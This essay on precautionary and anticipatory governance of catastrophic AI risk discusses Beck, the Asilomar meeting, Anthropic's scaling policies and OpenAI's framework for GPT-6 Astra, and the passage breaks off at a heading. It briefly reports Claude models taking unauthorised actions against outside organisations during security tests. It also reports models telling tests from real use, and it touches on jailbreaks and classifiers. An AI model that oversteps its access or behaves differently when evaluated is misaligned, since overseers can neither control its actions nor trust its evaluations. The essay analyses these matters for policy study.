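# Precautionary and Anticipatory Governance of Catastrophic AI Risk

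## Risks that cannot be calculated or pinned on anyone, and the main ways of governing them

Precautionary governance and anticipatory governance are two approaches to dangers that nobody can yet measure. Precaution means restricting an activity that may cause serious harm, without waiting for scientists to settle whether it does. Anticipatory governance means developing foresight, gathering information and building institutions early, so that people can still steer a technology when its effects become clear. Both ideas developed around other technologies, such as industrial chemicals and genetic engineering. Lawyers, governments and AI companies now apply them to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that an AI system causes or enables mass deaths, enormous economic damage or a permanent loss of human control.

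Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) releases a model that is good at solving laboratory problems. A software firm adapts the model into a research assistant, and in doing so weakens the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. A cloud company runs the assistant. A customer with bad intentions uses it to get past the steps where amateurs normally fail, buys genetic material from a supplier that does not check its orders, and starts an engineered epidemic. Nobody can calculate the likelihood of this from past frequency, because there is no record of such events. Blame is also hard to assign. The customer is clearly at fault, but he may never be found, and everyone else has an excuse. The developer can blame the firm for weakening the safeguards, the firm can blame the developer for building the dangerous ability, the cloud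 company can cite its terms of service, and the supplier can say that no law required it to check orders.

Experts also disagree about the wider danger. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article on international law, found no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence. They add that most experts who warn of the threat consider it unclear rather than probable, and conclude that it cannot be dismissed. The article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed a panel of mostly European policymakers, academics and think-tank staff, who were less alarmed. At least half expected significant risks from AI within two decades, but only 18 per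 cent (about four people out of 22) expected extreme ones. The two results do not really conflict, because the questions and respondents were different. Both polls count opinions and do not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past statistics (as with house fires). He called all other cases "uncertainty". He thought they usually arise because the situation is too unusual for anyone to form such a group.

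Insurance works by grouping risks. If an insurer covers *n* houses, each with the same known chance *p* of burning down in a year, independently of the others, it expects *np* fires, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). With 10,000 houses and *p* = 1/1,000, it expects 10 fires, give or take about 3. With a million houses, it expects 1,000 fires, give or take about 32. The typical deviation falls from about a third of the expected number to about 3 per cent, so the insurer can set a premium with a small margin. An insurer can't do the same for the epidemic, because no series of past cases supplies a value for *p*, and the losses would not be independent, since one epidemic would strike a large share of the policyholders at once.

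Knight added, however, that a person facing a single, isolated decision treats an unmeasurable uncertainty just as he would a measurable risk. He expresses his opinion as "*a* successes in *b* trials" and acts on it. An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent does much the same. The number may be a sensible guide for that researcher, but it is still an opinion. Insurers, courts and regulators have to justify their decisions to other people, so they cannot rely on it as they would on a fire statistic.

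The line between risk and uncertainty is not fixed. Knight thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group them by a common element. More common AI harms, such as fraud or minor accidents, should probably become more like risks in his sense as claims accumulate. Catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to provide that kind of data.

### Dangers that nobody answers for

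The German sociologist Ulrich Beck built a theory of modern society on hazards that cannot be calculated or blamed on anyone. In *World at Risk*, he distinguished natural dangers from hazards that come from human decisions, and used the phrase "manufactured uncertainties" for the newer hazards that arise as side effects of technological and economic progress. His standard example is CFCs, a family of cooling agents. In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) recalled that the chemists Rowland and Molina first suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer in 1974, about forty-five years after the coolant was discovered. Until then, people who used CFCs in refrigerators had no reason to suspect this effect.

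According to Beck, such hazards have three features. First, they cross borders and reach later generations, through chains of cause and effect so long that nobody can assign causes reliably. Second, they cannot be calculated, because scientists lack the knowledge and people disagree about values. Third, money cannot compensate for them. Industrial society tolerated accidents because it could compensate the victims, but once the climate has changed irreversibly, compensation comes too late. Private insurance fails for related reasons, since an insurer cannot price a loss without a probability or pay for one that ruins everybody. In 2006, Beck already listed artificial intelligence, along with genetic modification, among the technologies he thought would weaken the state's monopoly on force.

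The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident illustrates the scale of such risks. Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, reports that it contaminated over 200,000 square kilometres and affected over 5 million people, and expects the dismantling and clean-up to take another hundred years. Most of the people who will pay for that work had no say in how the reactor was run.

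"Organised irresponsibility" is Beck's name for arrangements in which many institutions help to produce a danger and nobody can hold any one of them to account for it. In Galantino's more suspicious definition, the actors produce and distribute the risks together and *manage* to escape responsibility for them. She explains that holding someone responsible requires tracing the action back to an agent and making that agent answer for the results, and that both assume the agent could have foreseen those results. A fine division of labour undermines the tracing because each participant contributes only a piece, so no one can be singled out as the cause. If a court cannot trace the damage to a single person or organisation, it can hardly convict anyone, so political irresponsibility leads to legal non-liability.

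In the epidemic example, every company may have obeyed every rule that applied to it. That is the "organised" part. It takes no conspiracy, because the ordinary rules, each sensible enough in its own field, leave the gap between them. (The phrase is older than Beck. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills used it in 1951, as Galantino notes, for the anonymity of power in large organisations, where people can no longer see who is in charge.)

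One of Galantino's own cases suggests that the responsibility gap is narrower than the theory implies. After a very serious accident at the ThyssenKrupp works in Turin in 2007, the complexity of the plant's safety systems made it hard to assign a direct cause, yet the trial still revealed serious failings by individuals. Galantino worries that singling out a few people lets everyone else escape blame, which is a fair concern but a different one from the claim that courts can find no one to blame.

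Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003), in *Megaprojects and Risk*, a study of bridges, tunnels and other giant construction projects, accept Beck's diagnosis that risk runs through modern life. But they raise the more basic objection that Beck and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens use risk "mainly as a metaphor for mature modernity", whereas a government needs help deciding whether to build a tunnel. Beck also uses the word loosely, applying it to financial crises, mad cow disease, terrorism, nuclear waste and climate change. Scientists can calculate parts of some of these, but the parts they cannot calculate are not risk in Knight's terms. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, however, credits Beck with clarifying the concept after his first book on it in 1986.

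The claim about insurance also needs qualifying. The actuarial writer Michael Fackler sees signs that terrorism has become insurable, often with government support, and cites the British scheme Pool Re and the German insurer Extremus. Beck's example was terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, whose attacks are much harder to insure against than the bombing of an office block, so Fackler's evidence does not refute him. But it suggests that whether a danger is insurable depends partly on who is willing to back the policy.

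### Prevention, precaution and reaction

People can act on a danger at different stages of knowledge. Prevention means acting in advance against a hazard whose cause is established and whose likelihood people can estimate. Building for earthquakes is an example. Seismologists can estimate how often and how hard a region shakes, and engineers know why buildings fall down, which is enough to write a building code. Beck overstates this knowledge in claiming that scientists can predict earthquakes with reasonable accuracy, since nobody can predict the day one will strike.

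Precautionary measures rest on thinner evidence. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Regulators had a plausible chemical mechanism but no confirmed loss of ozone.

Reaction means acting after harm or a near miss has occurred. In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans because the manufacturer had dissolved it in a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The law was a reaction to one disaster, but it works as a precaution for every later drug. What prompts a measure is therefore separate from how it works, though the two are easily confused.

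The precautionary principle makes precaution a general rule, and it has a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in the Rio Declaration at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the declaration, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective narrow the rule considerably. Even where it applies, it only rules out one reason for delay, and it neither specifies what a government should do nor places a burden of proof on anyone.

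The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when scientists, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Wingspread Statement dropped the requirement that the harm be serious or irreversible; a threat of harm to health or the environment was enough. It also placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public, so the proponent had to produce evidence and would lose if it was lacking. The European Commission's 2000 version is closer to the Rio Declaration. Critics argue that strict precaution defeats itself because inaction is dangerous too.

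Beck describes the dispute as one between laissez-faire, which treats a thing as safe until it is proven dangerous, and precaution, which treats nothing as safe until it is proven harmless. His version of precaution goes further than the Wingspread text, which shifts the burden of proof to a technology's proponents but sets no standard for meeting it. If proponents had to prove harmlessness beyond doubt, no new technology could pass, but if a reasonable case were enough, strong precaution would look much like ordinary drug approval.

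Who bears the burden of proof matters most when little is known. If neither side can prove its case, the side that has to prove it loses, even if it is right. Beck's most uncomfortable example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its planners justified at least partly as a way to keep chemical or nuclear weapons from reaching terrorists, though nobody could know whether that would happen. He grants that a decision not to invade would also have been made without knowing. But he thinks politicians tend to overreact because failing to act harms them far more.

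Druzin and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the threat of human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours, and their own wording varies. Their abstract says states should not postpone preventive measures, which is roughly the Rio Declaration's version. Their introduction uses a much stronger version, which requires "extreme caution" wherever the probability of serious harm is unclear. If they are right about the law, a state owes the world some action on AI, but the weak form of the principle would not determine whether that action should be a reporting duty, a licence or a ban, or when the state could stop.

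### Anticipatory governance

CFCs also illustrate a problem of timing. In 1930 manufacturers could have dropped them at little cost, but no one knew of a reason to. By 1974 chemists had found one, but refrigerators and spray cans all over the world depended on CFCs. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general pattern in 1980. People can easily change a technology early on, when they do not know its effects, but by the time they do, it is hard to change. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that this Collingridge dilemma may be most apparent in AI, where the risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed a system at scale. Laws that take years to pass make the dilemma worse.

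Anticipatory governance is an attempt to escape the dilemma without predicting the future. Ojanen and colleagues take their definition from the political scientist David Guston, who in 2014 described it as a capacity to manage emerging technologies while people can still do so effectively. It has three components. Foresight means working through several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Engagement means involving the public before opinions and investments become hard to change. Integration means having social and natural scientists work together during the research.

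The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the idea into a framework for governments in 2024. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence (systematic information about where a technology is going), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Agile regulation includes regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it.

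Anticipatory governance need not restrict anything. A government could hire people to test AI models, collect incident reports and rehearse for an emergency without banning any products. This is the main difference from precaution, and people's views of it depend on how soon they expect trouble. Those who think the fears are premature see an inexpensive way to keep options open. Others fear an early and irreversible catastrophe, and worry that officials would see the danger coming but have no instruction to stop it. Their worry seems right as far as it goes, because having the capacity to act doesn't settle when to use it. But precaution needs that capacity too, since anyone who imposes a restriction in ignorance needs somebody to gather the evidence that would justify lifting it.

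Governments may not build such a capacity. Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts. They invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 took part. The panel broadly agreed that whether Europe's AI rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their technical details or scope. It also rated the policies it found most desirable as less probable and less feasible. These included greater citizen participation, which is supposed to be part of anticipatory governance. The panel was small and had almost nobody from industry (two respondents in the first round, one in the second), but its members knew European AI policy well.

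### Four questions, and the Asilomar meeting

"Precautionary" and "anticipatory" are broad labels, and a single measure can earn both. Four plainer questions say more about what a developer or a regulator has actually done:

1. What triggered the action?
2. Who had to prove what?
3. What did the action restrict?
4. Who could lift the restriction, and on what evidence?

Beck asked similar questions about hazards in general: who determines that something is dangerous, what counts as proof when all knowledge is contested, and who decides on compensation. He saw the answers as a form of power.

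A good first case is the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Scientists suspected that some experiments could be dangerous, though no one had fallen ill. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium of a kind that lives in the human gut, but he put the experiment off after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide how the work could resume.

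The burden fell on the scientists who wanted to do the experiments, and critics did not have to prove that the experiments were dangerous. This burden was fairly light, because the scientists had to match their safety measures to the estimated hazard but did not have to prove the work harmless. Most experiments could go ahead under physical containment, which ranged from careful laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and biological containment, which used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants recommended postponing a few kinds of work, such as experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

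The scientists at Asilomar had no legal power to enforce or lift the restrictions they recommended. That power went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that paid for much of the research, which turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The NIH relaxed them step by step from the late 1970s, after risk-assessment experiments and several years without a known accident had made the feared harms look unlikely. The guidelines bound laboratories that took NIH money, but private companies could choose whether to follow them.

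## How Anthropic promised, applied and revised a precautionary policy

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American frontier developer that makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises about models it had not yet built. Much like the approach at Asilomar, the policy called for safeguards that would grow stricter as the danger rose. Anthropic has since replaced that text several times, but its basic device, the if-then commitment, has spread. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

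### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place, or stop work, if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The developer chooses a capability threshold, such as enough skill in biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

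As a last step, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI.

A pause only helps if the warning comes early enough, so the 2023 policy also set a testing schedule. It measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold. Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements, and to keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold. If today's model would need six times its effective compute to reach a threshold, a model with four times as much is still short by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, so the next round of tests should catch the problem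 in time.

The arithmetic depends on measuring how far a model is from the threshold, which nobody could do with confidence. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

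Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and the fixed tests. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This gave Anthropic more freedom in how it tested, but it also meant that the commitment would apply in case of doubt. An if-then commitment is close to prevention if it applies only once tests have shown a dangerous ability. It becomes precautionary when it applies until the developer has shown that the ability is absent, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

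### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic applied the rule about doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used for a model before. The company wrote in its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The policy required them unless Anthropic could determine that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. After similar tests, Anthropic released a sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, so the rule did not lead to stricter safeguards for every new model.

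The evidence suggested that Opus 4 was dangerous but did not establish it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique published on launch day, cited a *TIME* report that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic later described the general problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This is uncertainty in Knight's sense, and evidence may keep arriving too late to turn it into a risk with known probabilities.

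ASL-2 had relied mainly on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic theft. For ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block those about weapons. More powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic also limited the traffic leaving its systems to protect the model's weights. The weights are a large file, so this limit would make them hard for a thief to copy out.

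These measures left several gaps. Anthropic gave some users access to models without the classifiers' restrictions. It also remained worried about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. The security measures were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a jailbreak than a theft. That argument is reasonable for the danger from novices, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, and the critic used the word "backpedalling" in the title.

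The classifiers were fully precautionary, because Anthropic restricted what customers could do before it knew whether the model was dangerous. The limits on outgoing traffic were closer to prevention, since people already understand how hackers steal data. Neither measure stopped the model from going on sale, and Anthropic later said it had managed ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The technical report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards while its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not require them. The decision therefore showed that Anthropic would accept a moderate burden for the sake of precaution, but it did not test the company's promise to stop.

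Other developers took similar steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, found that multiple companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a policy that relies on such tests may miss a dangerous ability.

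### How twelve companies' policies scored

A company that acts carefully in one case may still have promised very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) examined the written commitments of twelve developers. The researchers, from SaferAI, based 65 weighted criteria on practice in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other hazardous industries. They scored every company on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

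Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses, came last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
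| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. To address the loss of human control over AI, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. Independent oversight was also rare. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

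The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they accept that scoring involves judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the framework they used as a benchmark, and other researchers might have weighted the criteria differently. A young industry would naturally do badly against nuclear power, but the gap between 18 and 54 per cent is harder to excuse because at least one competitor had already adopted each of the missing practices.

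Their most important finding for precaution is that most companies hedged the last step of the if-then commitment. They used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic measures like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. Several companies also measured their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models. The researchers warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time, since each company could point to the others.

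### Version 3.0 and the condition about competitors

Two months later Anthropic moved in that direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter alone.

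Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the zone of ambiguity had made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold had been crossed. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example of the third problem, Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, which had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

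These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. As an invented example, suppose three developers do equal amounts of business and add 1, 2 and 3 units of danger, 6 in all. If the most careful one stops and its business disappears, the total falls to 5. If its customers split equally between the other two, each of those grows by half, and the total rises to 3 + 4.5 = 7.5. Whether a lone pause helps therefore depends on how much of the business moves to other developers, and on whether they would have gone as fast without that competitor.

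Critics contest that last point in particular. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards very powerful AI makes others race too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), acknowledging that being ahead gives the company more power to pull others towards good practice but also speeds up the field. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of a situation in which a lone pause would make the world less safe, but wrote in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

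In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, an Anthropic insider expected some readers to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but it also means that outsiders had treated the original pledge as more binding than it was.

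Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, both in an appendix about competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their level of safety. The bar for "highly capable" is high, since the original wording referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

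The promises in the appendix do not oblige Anthropic to wait in the case that worries people most, in which it has several close competitors and at least one of them is careless. The burden of proof on stopping has also largely moved from the company to those arguing for restraint. In 2025, Anthropic applied safeguards because it could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Under the appendix, if Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are, the condition for a delay is not met and it may carry on.

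In exchange, the new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more information. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls public targets and not hard commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's body of trustees, must explicitly approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. These requirements are closer to anticipatory governance than to precaution. The roadmap has had some effect. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported completing an automated system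 for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target.

### New thresholds and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the chemical and biological thresholds that applied to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The lower threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

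In February the higher threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. The newer wording is more exact, and it lowers the scale of harm required, which had been far beyond that of COVID-19. But it requires a more capable model, because a model can greatly help a team without being able to replace the specialist. Finding that a model has crossed either threshold also has milder consequences than it would have had under the 2023 pledge. At the lower threshold, Anthropic keeps or improves its ASL-3 protections. At the higher one, it extends protections at least that strong to more uses and shares what it learns about the threat with policymakers. Neither finding by itself requires the company to hold the model back.

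Anthropic nevertheless halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused higher-risk training that summer, after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations during security tests. Training of unreleased models stopped for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

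Anthropic made these pauses in response to actual breaches. They went further than the ASL-3 decision, because Anthropic stopped some of its work instead of adding a filter. The policy had not required them. In April Anthropic had only clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Its thresholds would have been little help in predicting its behaviour that summer, because they describe model capabilities and the pauses followed from what models had done in badly controlled tests.

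On 30 November Amodei announced a second delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and security than it then had, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

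If Amodei's account is right, the November delay is Anthropic's clearest act of precaution. The company postponed training a model until its safeguards improved, as its 2023 policy had promised. The summer's breaches probably made the decision easier, even if they did not directly cause it. The delay was also commercially risky. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. The delay also came soon after Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, which raised $81 billion, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

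The delay weakens the case for version 3.0 somewhat, since Anthropic slowed down alone in a close race. But a six-week delay is easier for a company to accept than the open-ended pause that the old pledge might have required. Amodei still rejects such a pause. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Those who think AI is too dangerous to build therefore have to prove the case for a full stop, and Anthropic judges whether they have. thezvi considers even the company's best practices "woefully inadequate" and notes that it only sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing.

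The delay was still in effect in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic had also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. It expected to start training the next model that same month.

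## How OpenAI acted when it could not rule out critical danger in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published its own if-then commitments, called the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. In August 2026, it had to apply the framework's strictest level for the first time, to a model it had not yet released, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's skill at hacking.

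### What "High" and "Critical" require

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in force that August dated from 15 April 2025. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for each kind of ability.

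| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
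| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

To count as Critical in hacking, a model must either be able to produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" or meet the alternative condition about new kinds of attack. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

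Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also secure the model during development, and if the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. A Critical model could do severe damage even if it is never released, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development. It must also "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

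That last condition is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the standard and, read literally, the halt ends once the company has specified the safeguards. OpenAI would still have a general duty to have sufficient safeguards. The April 2025 text gives several pages of example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

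An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI said the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. A board committee can review decisions and the board itself can reverse them, but the framework gives nobody outside the company that power.

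Like Anthropic's later policy, the framework has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after it rigorously confirms what the other developer has done and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards when it is in doubt about competitors, whereas Anthropic's appendix releases Anthropic from its promise to delay when it has such doubts. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in its public statements about Astra.

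### Earlier launches that OpenAI treated as High

OpenAI had already taken precautions when it was unsure whether a model had reached the lower threshold, High. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks by itself, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution. By December it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to a short Bloomberg notice (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it launched as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

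This practice went further than the framework required. Under the framework, the advisory group weighs all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and staff start work on safeguards if it seems likely to cross one. OpenAI had no rule for cases of doubt like the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. It took on the burden of proof voluntarily and could presumably have dropped it.

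Treating a model as High also placed a fairly light burden on OpenAI, which could sell the model once the safeguards were ready. OpenAI went ahead with both launches. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed.

OpenAI later treated Astra the same way in biology, although the test results left room for doubt. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one set of virology questions, Astra scored 56 per cent, against about 31 per cent for a human expert at roughly the 80th percentile. But OpenAI thought two of those three tests might have become too easy to be informative, and Astra fell short on the fourth,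 which involved correcting faulty laboratory procedures. The company treated the model as High but noted that studies in working laboratories might change its assessment.

### From doubt to release

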